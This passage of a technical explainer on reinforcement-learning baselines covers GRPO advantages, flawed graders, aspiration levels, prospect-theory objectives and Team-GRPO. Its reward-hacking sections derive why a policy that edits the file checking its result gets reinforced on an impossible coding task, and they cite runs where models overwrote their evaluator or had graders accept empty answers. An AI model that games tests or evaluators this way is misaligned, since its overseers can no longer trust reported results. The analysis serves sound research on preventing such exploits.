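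To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues measured how common a phrase was before training and whether responses containing it scored above or below average with the true grader. Rewarding a common phrase that went with worse responses caused collapse, while rewarding one that went with better responses caused a plateau. Rare phrases that went with worse responses tended to disappear before they could do harm.

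In group-based training, the plateaus occur when all the answers in a group get the same reward, which makes their advantages zero. In another test, the grader accepted answers that were only approximately right. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly every answer, so nearly every group had zero advantages and training stopped pushing the policy to become more accurate.

The grader's initial error rate was a poor predictor of the training outcome. When the researchers narrowed the range of accepted answers to one side of the correct number, the grader made fewer mistakes at first, but training went worse. The narrower range probably pushed the model towards answers that were consistently too high or too low.

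Rejecting right answers is usually less dangerous, because the policy can learn to avoid whatever triggers the rejection. When the grader rejected every answer in English, the Qwen model switched to Chinese, and the OLMo model inserted repetitive English words that caused errors in the language detector. Both models then improved at arithmetic, though later than with a perfect grader.

Real graders can have such flaws too. When Plesner and colleagues used a small language model as the grader, it gave rising rewards while the true quality of the programs fell from a peak of 0.704 to 0.652. With a larger grader, true quality ended at 0.869. They trained only once with each grader and didn't identify a particular trick, so this is only suggestive evidence of reward hacking.

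### A task with no honest solution

Reward hacking is especially easy to reinforce when no honest attempt can succeed. Suppose a coding task contains a test that no correct program can pass, and a policy makes eight attempts. If all eight fail, every reward and every advantage is 0, so the task has no effect on the policy.

Now suppose one attempt passes by exploiting the test, for example by editing the file that checks the result. The group mean is 1/8, or 0.125, and the standard deviation is √7/8, or about 0.33. The scores are

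exploit: (1 − 0.125) / 0.33 = +2.65

each honest failure: (0 − 0.125) / 0.33 = −0.38

The update makes the exploit more likely and all seven honest attempts less likely. An attempt that correctly reports the task is impossible also gets −0.38, because it receives the same reward as any other failure.

The same exploit gains much less on a task the policy can solve. If four honest attempts pass, three fail and one exploits the test, all five passing attempts score +0.77, so the exploit has no advantage over honest success. It also has to work reliably to match honest attempts, whereas on the impossible task an exploit that works 10% of the time still beats honest attempts, which never work.

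Dividing by the spread makes the effect larger but doesn't cause it. Without the division, the exploit would score +0.875 and each honest failure −0.125, the same ratio as with it. DAPO would discard every group from this task except those that contain a successful exploit.

If the grader accepted one of eight honest failures by chance, that attempt would also score +2.65, so a random mistake would look the same in a single update. But over many groups, random mistakes would raise the score of each kind of attempt in proportion to how often the policy makes it, and the effects would cancel on average. The exploit's gains accumulate because it passes every time.

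Luck still affects whether the process begins. If the policy uses the exploit in 1% of its attempts, only about 8% of groups of eight will contain it. A policy that never produces the exploit gets no update from the task, just as in Rad and colleagues' theory, where training cannot increase the probability of an answer that starts at zero. Two runs with the same settings could end up very different because one happened to find the exploit early.

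These scores are a derivation, not an experimental result, and they assume that the policy can't pass the task in any other way. Gupta and Joshi describe a theory of exploitable errors under group-based training as an open problem. But several experiments in their survey fit parts of the argument:

- Wu and colleagues let a policy overwrite its own evaluator. Early attempts at hacking failed and became rarer, but hacking later returned and succeeded, most readily when honest reward was scarce. One model ended up hacking in 99.9% of attempts and solving 1.2% of problems.
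- Li and colleagues used GRPO with a language model as the grader. In 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems, the policy collapsed, mostly by giving empty answers that the grader accepted.
- Khalifa and colleagues first trained six models on examples of which only 1.2% contained hacking. Two of them began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Without those examples, two of eight models learned to hack, and their true performance stopped improving but didn't collapse.

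Wu and colleagues' result bears most directly on the impossible task, because it links hacking to a shortage of reward for honest attempts. Li and colleagues' runs split as one would expect if chance decides whether a policy finds an exploit and training then reinforces it. Egashira and colleagues got similar results with Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the spread, so that division isn't needed to produce them.

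## What if beating the reference point becomes the goal?

If a policy is rewarded for beating a reference point, it can gain by keeping the reference point low, by gambling to get past it, or by lowering the rewards of the attempts it is compared with. A baseline used only to compute an update creates none of these incentives, because no action gets credit or blame for its effect on later baselines.

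Whether subtracting a running mean changes the goal depends on how the algorithm credits actions. If it updates each action only on that action's own margin over the mean, the mean is a baseline. If it adds up the margins over an episode and credits each action with all the margins that follow, the mean becomes part of the goal, because earlier actions can affect the mean used in later margins.

### A bar that rises with success

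Let b₀ be the running mean at the start of an episode and bₜ its value after step t. The update rule from before, bₜ = bₜ₋₁ + α(rₜ − bₜ₋₁), can be rearranged to give the margin at each step:

rₜ − bₜ₋₁ = (bₜ − bₜ₋₁) / α

When we add these margins over T steps, every intermediate mean appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last remain:

sum of (reward − previous running mean) = (b_T − b₀) / α

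An agent that maximises its total margin therefore maximises the final running mean, which depends mostly on recent rewards. The reward at step t has weight (1 − α)^(T − t). With α = 0.1 and 50 steps, the first reward counts about 0.006 times as much as the last.

For example, a windfall of 10 points at the first step adds 10 to that step's margin. But it also raises the reference point by 1 at the second step, 0.9 at the third, 0.81 at the fourth and so on, which reduces the later margins by a total of 9.94. The windfall therefore adds only 0.06 to the total margin, so an agent would choose 1 point at the last step over 10 points at the first.

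This affects the timing of rewards but not the agent's attitude to luck. Each reward still enters the total in proportion to its size, so good and bad luck cancel on average. If the agent plays the Safe/Gamble game at every step, it still does best by always gambling. Because all the weights are positive, the agent also never gains by turning down a reward that wouldn't reduce later ones.

A plain average of all past rewards is worse, because the first few rewards move it so much. The weight of the reward at step t is then

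1 − [1/t + 1/(t + 1) + … + 1/(T − 1)]

In a 50-step episode, this is −3.48 for the first reward and stays negative through step 18. The agent would get a higher total by deliberately doing badly for the first 18 steps.

The running mean makes late rewards count for more than early ones because the episode ends. An early reward raises the mean for many later steps, while the last reward raises it for none. If the task never ends and a discount factor γ shrinks later margins, every reward's usual discounted weight is multiplied by the same factor, (1 − γ) / (1 − γ + αγ), which is about 0.09 for γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1. The agent therefore ranks policies as it would without the running mean.

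### Agents rewarded for beating expectations

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, simulated agents whose reward included two reference points. They wanted to know why people get used to good fortune and compare themselves with others, when both habits tend to make them less happy. Each agent learned from

w₁ × r + w₂ × (r − Q) + w₃ × (r − ρ)

Here r is the reward from the task, Q is the agent's current estimate of the action's value, and ρ is a standard called the "aspiration level". The second term compares the reward with that estimate, and the third compares it with the aspiration level. For each type of agent, the researchers searched for the weights and aspiration level that earned the most task reward.

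The agents used Q-learning to find food in a small grid of squares with walls and hazards. Food gave a reward of 1 and most other squares gave 0. The table shows the average total task reward for the best agent of each type:

| Environment | Task reward only | Expectation only | Aspiration only | Expectation and aspiration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can stay at the food | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
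| Agent moves to a random square after reaching the food | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Food changes place every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

The aspiration level helped because it made the agents explore. With an aspiration level of 0.9, an empty square gives a reward of −0.9, so the agent soon rates visited squares below unvisited ones, which still have their starting value of zero. Without an aspiration level, the agent rates visited and unvisited empty squares equally until it happens to find the food.

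In these tasks, subtracting a fixed ρ at every step doesn't change which policy is best, because every policy loses the same amount. The gain came from faster learning. The researchers also had an extra setting to tune for agents with an aspiration level, which may account for a little of those agents' lead.

The expectation term does change what the agent prefers. When learning settles, the value of an action satisfies

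Q = [(w₁ + w₂ + w₃) × r − w₃ × ρ + γ × (best next value)] / (1 + w₂)

This is ordinary Q-learning with rescaled rewards and a discount factor of γ / (1 + w₂). With γ = 0.99, w₂ = w₃ = 1 and ρ = 0.95, the formula gives the food square a value of 1.04, which matches the figure Dubey and colleagues report. The effective discount factor is then 0.495. An agent with the expectation term alone, at the same weight, would choose 1 point now over 10 points four steps later, whereas the task-only agent would wait.

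A short horizon helped when the food moved, because the agent hadn't built up a high value for the old location and left it quickly. The task-only agent valued the old food square at about 100 in a simplified version of the task and stayed there long after the food was gone.

Aspiration levels could also do harm. In a larger grid, where each visit to the food sent the agent elsewhere, some agents learned to avoid the food. Empty squares lost value with each visit, and reaching the food sent the agent back to them. In a simplified version, one agent standing next to the food took three steps to reach it instead of one. Adding the expectation term prevented this and raised the average total in the larger grid from 103 to 130.

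The best aspiration level also depended on the task. When agents chose repeatedly among ten options whose average rewards kept drifting, an agent with a steadily rising aspiration level earned 34,609 on average, compared with 32,220 for the task-only agent and 30,880 for an agent with a fixed level. But that agent's own reward, measured against its rising aspiration level, kept falling. Dubey and colleagues treat this reward as a simple stand-in for happiness, much as Daswani and Leike did with prediction error, and describe the agent as increasingly dissatisfied even though it did well. When the ten options were nearly equal, comparison made the agent dissatisfied without improving its performance.

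In all these simulations the researchers set the aspiration level, including any changes to it, in advance. The agents couldn't lower it by doing badly, so the experiments don't test the incentive to delay rewards. Dubey and colleagues leave the question of how an agent might learn its own aspiration level to future work.

### When losses count more than gains

Subtracting a reference point treats a gain of 5 and a loss of 5 as equal and opposite. If the learner reacts more strongly to losses, good and bad luck no longer cancel out, and the learner comes to avoid risk.

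Beggs (2021), in *Reference Points and Learning*, works out which preferences this produces. The agent has an expectation V for each state, which serves as its reference point. After each step, it changes V according to the gain or loss:

V(s) ← V(s) + α × Φ(r + γV(s′) − V(s))

If Φ leaves its input unchanged, this is ordinary value learning, and V approaches the average discounted reward. But suppose Φ halves gains and leaves losses as they are. The expectation for Gamble then settles where weighted gains and losses balance:

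0.6 × 0.5 × (10 − V) = 0.4 × V

This gives V ≈ 4.3, although Gamble's average is 6. The agent would therefore choose Safe, which is worth 5. It prefers Safe whenever gains count less than two thirds as much as losses.

The 4.3 is a certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the agent treats as just as good as the gamble. Beggs proves that, over many steps, the agent learns to value each state as

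V(s) = r + certainty equivalent of γV(s′)

This is a form of Epstein–Zin preferences, which economists use in models of saving and investment. They usually derive these preferences from axioms about rational choice, but here a simple learning rule produces them. With a suitable Φ, the rule also produces disappointment aversion, an established theory in which people give extra weight to outcomes below what they expected.

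The proof requires step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate, continued exploration and a limit on how steep or flat Φ can be. It also requires a condition on how the certainty equivalent responds when every outcome rises by the same amount, and the example above meets that condition. If rewards are random even when the state and action are fixed, the resulting preferences can be inconsistent over time, so the agent may abandon a plan it preferred earlier. Beggs's result is a theorem about an idealised learner and doesn't show that people or trained networks learn this way.

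This agent has no reason to perform badly in order to lower its expectations, because its choices depend on present and future rewards. The reference point affects its attitude to risk because the agent treats gains and losses unequally.

A fixed reference point can have a similar effect if it is part of the objective. Lepel and Barakat (2024), in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*, study an objective based on a psychological theory of how people judge risk. One standard version values a gain of x above the reference point at x^0.88 and a loss of x at −2.25 × x^0.88. The theory also distorts probabilities, but the reference point alone is enough to change the choice between Safe and Gamble:

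| Reference point | Average value of Gamble | Value of Safe | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.55 | 4.12 | Gamble |
| 5 | −1.24 | 0 | Safe |
| 10 | −6.83 | −9.27 | Gamble |

If the reference point is 5, Safe breaks even and Gamble risks a loss. Raising it to 10 makes Safe a certain loss, while Gamble has a chance of avoiding one.

Lepel and Barakat derive a policy gradient for this objective by replacing the total reward in the usual formula with a transformed value that depends on the reference point. As in the usual formula, subtracting a baseline from this value doesn't change the average update. An algorithm can therefore use a reference point that changes the goal and still add a baseline without changing the goal further.

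They also prove that the best policy may have to depend on how much reward the agent has already collected. The best action in the same state can then differ between two episodes because one had better luck earlier.

### Rewards for passing a bar

The effect is strongest when the reward depends only on whether a result passes the bar. Suppose the bar is 8, and the policy chooses between a certain 7 and a gamble with equal chances of 10 and 0. Only the gamble can pass, and it does so half the time, so the policy learns to gamble. It then earns 5 points on average instead of 7.

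Using 8 as a baseline would not have this effect. The gamble's margins would be +2 and −8, which average −3, while the certain 7 would have a margin of −1. Both options have a negative average margin, but the average update would still favour the 7.

A pass-or-fail reward also makes choices depend on earlier luck when the threshold applies to a total. Suppose the policy makes this choice twice and needs at least 16 points. If it gambles first and wins, it should take the certain 7 and finish with 17. If it takes the 7 first, it must gamble, because another 7 would bring it to only 14.

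The bar can also come from the policy's own past results. *Ranked Reward* (Laterre and colleagues, 2018) trained systems on packing puzzles this way, giving a solution +1 if it beat a chosen percentile of the system's recent results and −1 if it fell short. This gave a single-player puzzle something like an opponent that improved along with the player. The method makes sense when a solution always gets the same score, because a better solution to the same puzzle can't be less likely to pass.

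When outcomes are random, a percentile bar can reward gambling. Suppose the two actions are the same as before, the bar is the 75th percentile of recent results, and a result equal to the bar scores 0. If the policy gambles more than half the time, more than a quarter of its results are 10, so the bar is 10. The certain 7 then always scores −1, while the gamble scores 0 when it wins and −1 when it loses, for an average of −0.5. The policy therefore gambles more and more often.

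If the policy gambles less than half the time, the bar is 7. The certain 7 then scores 0, and the gamble's +1 and −1 also average to 0, so training doesn't push the policy either way on average. But enough lucky wins can still move it past the halfway point, where the bar jumps to 10 and the policy is likely to end up always gambling. Luck early in training can therefore determine whether the final policy earns 5 points per choice or close to 7.

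### When an attempt affects its group's rewards

Group-based training can create a similar problem unintentionally. The proof that baselines are neutral assumes that an attempt's reward does not depend on the other attempts. Trainers break this assumption when they reward variety, for example by giving an answer a bonus for differing from the rest of its group. They usually do this because reinforcement learning tends to make a model's answers less varied.

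Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, work out what the group mean does in this case. They split the effect of an answer into two parts. Its *own value* is the average reward it gets itself, and its *externality* is its effect on the total reward of the other attempts in the group, averaged over what those attempts might be. For a group of K attempts, the expected update is in the direction that increases

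own value + c × externality

To raise the group's average reward, c should be +1, so that an answer gets full credit for helping the others. A baseline that doesn't depend on the group gives c = 0. The group-mean and leave-one-out baselines both give

c = −1/(K − 1)

The sign is negative because the leave-one-out score subtracts a baseline equal to 1/(K − 1) of the other attempts' total reward. An answer that raises that total also raises its own baseline, which lowers its score. Using the group mean instead only multiplies the score by (K − 1)/K.

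Training therefore favours answers that do better than the rest of their group, even by lowering the others' rewards. Gao and colleagues call this a tournament, because the scores in a group always add up to zero. They acknowledge that a designer might want c = 0, so that each answer gets credit only for its own reward, but a negative c serves neither purpose.

### Two attempts and a vanishing bonus

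With two attempts, a bonus for being different has no effect on the scores, however large it is. Both attempts get the bonus if their answers differ and neither does if they are the same, so after the mean is subtracted, the scores depend only on the difference in quality.

A common variant multiplies quality by a diversity factor, so the reward is q × (1 + λd), where q is the answer's quality, d its distance from the other answer and λ the weight on diversity. The first answer's score is then

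½ × (q₁ − q₂) × (1 + λd)

Two answers of equal quality both score zero, whether they are different or identical. Diversity affects the scores only when the qualities differ, and then it raises the better answer's score and lowers the weaker one's. If the qualities are 0.9 and 0.6 and λ is 2, the scores are ±0.15 when d is 0 and ±0.45 when d is 1. Increasing λ therefore strengthens the push towards the best single answer.

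Larger groups keep some of the bonus. For a bonus based on pairs of answers, the share that remains is

(K − 2) / [2(K − 1)]

This is zero for two attempts, 1/3 for four and 3/7 for eight. It never reaches 1/2 because a difference between two answers raises both their rewards, and in a very large group the update for each answer counts only that answer's half.

### Where the policy settles

Gao and colleagues use the identity to predict where training ends. Suppose four answers have qualities of 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, and each attempt also gets a bonus equal to the share of the other attempts with a different answer. At equilibrium, every answer still in use has the same value of

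quality + (1 + c) × (1 − the answer's probability)

With two attempts and a group mean, 1 + c is zero. Only quality remains, so the policy always gives the best answer. The predictions, in per cent, are:

| Method | Best answer | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 2 attempts | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GRPO, 4 attempts | 87.5 | 12.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GRPO, 8 attempts | 79.2 | 20.8 | 0 | 0 |
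| Baseline independent of the group | 75 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Highest average reward for the group | 53.7 | 28.7 | 13.8 | 3.7 |

GRPO here means the version that doesn't divide by the spread. As groups get larger, its result approaches the independent baseline's result rather than the result that is best for the group.

They tested these predictions on Qwen3.5-9B, a language model that answered each question with a single letter, so they could read the probability of every answer directly from the model. After 500 training steps, all 12 runs with an exact prediction were close to it. In each run, the differences between the predicted and actual probabilities of the four answers added up to at most 0.018.

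A larger bonus can sometimes correct the problem. In this example, tripling the bonus makes GRPO with four attempts settle on the same policy as the true gradient, and the experiment confirmed this. With two attempts, no bonus is large enough. Gao and colleagues prove that when the reward multiplies quality by distance, changing λ generally can't fix GRPO at any group size. In calculations with such a reward, the best λ they tried reached 11% of the achievable group reward with two attempts, 89% with four and 96% with eight.

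### The remedy

Their alternative, Team-GRPO, gives each attempt credit for what it adds to the group:

score = total reward of the group − K/(K − 1) × total reward without this attempt

This equals K times the change in the group's average reward when the attempt joins. The first total includes the attempt's full effect on the others. To get the second total, the trainer recalculates the other attempts' rewards as if this attempt had never existed, so the second total can't depend on the attempt and is a valid baseline.

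Suppose two attempts give the same answer, with a quality of 1, and a third gives a different answer, with a quality of 0.5. The diversity bonus is again the share of the other attempts with a different answer. Each matching attempt gets 1 + 0.5 and the third gets 0.5 + 1, so all three rewards are 1.5 and GRPO makes no update. The group total is 4.5. Without the third attempt, the matching two would get no bonus and their rewards would total 2, so the third attempt scores 4.5 − 1.5 × 2 = +1.5. Without one of the matching attempts, the remaining two rewards would total 3.5, so each matching attempt scores 4.5 − 1.5 × 3.5 = −0.75.

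The method needs only a little extra arithmetic when the reward compares pairs of answers, because the trainer has already made the comparisons. If a language model judges the whole set, each group needs K more judgements. In a group of two, removing one answer leaves nothing to compare the other with, so the method uses an estimate based on the remaining answer and the rest of the batch. In one calculation, the variance of the updates was 1.1 to 2.1 times that of RLOO for groups of at least four, and about five times for groups of three.

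### Tests on opinions and open-ended questions

The first larger test used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions and the answers people gave in different countries. The model had to answer as a randomly chosen adult from a given country, so that its answers over many attempts would match the spread of opinion there. The reward was higher for answers that were common in that country and lower when other attempts in the group gave the same answer.

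Gao and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B for 200 steps and tested it on 510 new questions. They measured error as the sum of squared differences between the model's answer shares and the real ones. Before training, the error was 0.20.

| Method | 2 attempts | 4 attempts | 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Team-GRPO | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

With two attempts, GRPO made the model much worse than before training. The penalty for matching answers applies equally to both attempts and cancels, so only the reward for common answers remains. On 97% of the test items, the model gave the same answer at least 90% of the time. The error was 0.51 with division by the spread and about the same without it. For this reward, the group mean did worse than a baseline that didn't depend on the group, which gave an error of 0.13.

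This is strong evidence for the theory, because the researchers predicted the collapse beforehand and the methods trained on the same reward. Gao and colleagues also compared Team-GRPO with Poly-EPO, an existing method for rewarding sets of answers. Poly-EPO's expected update has the same direction as Team-GRPO's, and it reached almost the same errors with four and eight attempts.

The second test used NoveltyBench, which asks open-ended questions and scores ten answers to each. "Distinct" is the number of meaningfully different answers among the ten, and "utility" adds up the quality of the new ones. The training reward was quality times a diversity factor, with λ = 2. The results are averages over three training runs:

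| Model | Utility | Distinct answers | Quality of first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.01 | 4.33 | 7.58 |
| GRPO, 2 attempts | 3.44 | 2.65 | 9.04 |
| Team-GRPO, 2 attempts | 4.61 | 4.56 | 8.51 |
| GRPO, 8 attempts | 4.12 | 3.51 | 9.07 |
| Team-GRPO, 8 attempts | 4.68 | 4.55 | 8.70 |

GRPO produced the best first answers, so a trainer who looked at one answer per question would think it had worked better. The loss of variety shows up only over several answers. When asked for a random prime number between 1 and 50, the GRPO model trained with two attempts gave 23 in seven out of ten answers, while the Team-GRPO model gave six different primes.

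The training reward and the benchmark scores came from models in the same family, which could have favoured Team-GRPO. But Team-GRPO also beat GRPO on both set measures when a different model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, judged 100 of the questions. GRPO had moved further from the original model, but Team-GRPO still did better when the researchers compared versions that had moved equally far. All these training experiments used a single 9B model and fairly short runs, so the size of the benefit elsewhere is less certain than the identity itself.

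### Rewards that the tournament doesn't affect

If each attempt's reward depends only on its own response, no attempt affects the rewards of the others. The externality is then constant and has no effect on the average update, whatever c is. This covers most training on mathematics and code, where a checker marks each answer separately. It also covers forecasts scored against one shared outcome, because the outcome affects every reward in the group but one forecast doesn't change another's reward.

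Some rewards that depend on the group are also safe. When the reward is the share of other attempts that an answer beats, the rewards in a group always add to the same total, and the group mean only enlarges the signal by a factor of K/(K − 1). When the reward is for agreeing with the group's majority answer, Gao and colleagues find that only the step size changes.

The effect of rewarding a group for its best result depends on how the trainer divides the reward among the attempts. If every attempt gets 1 point whenever at least one is right, all the rewards are equal and GRPO learns nothing. If the correct attempts split 1 point, GRPO settles on a policy as good as Team-GRPO's in the cases Gao and colleagues calculated.
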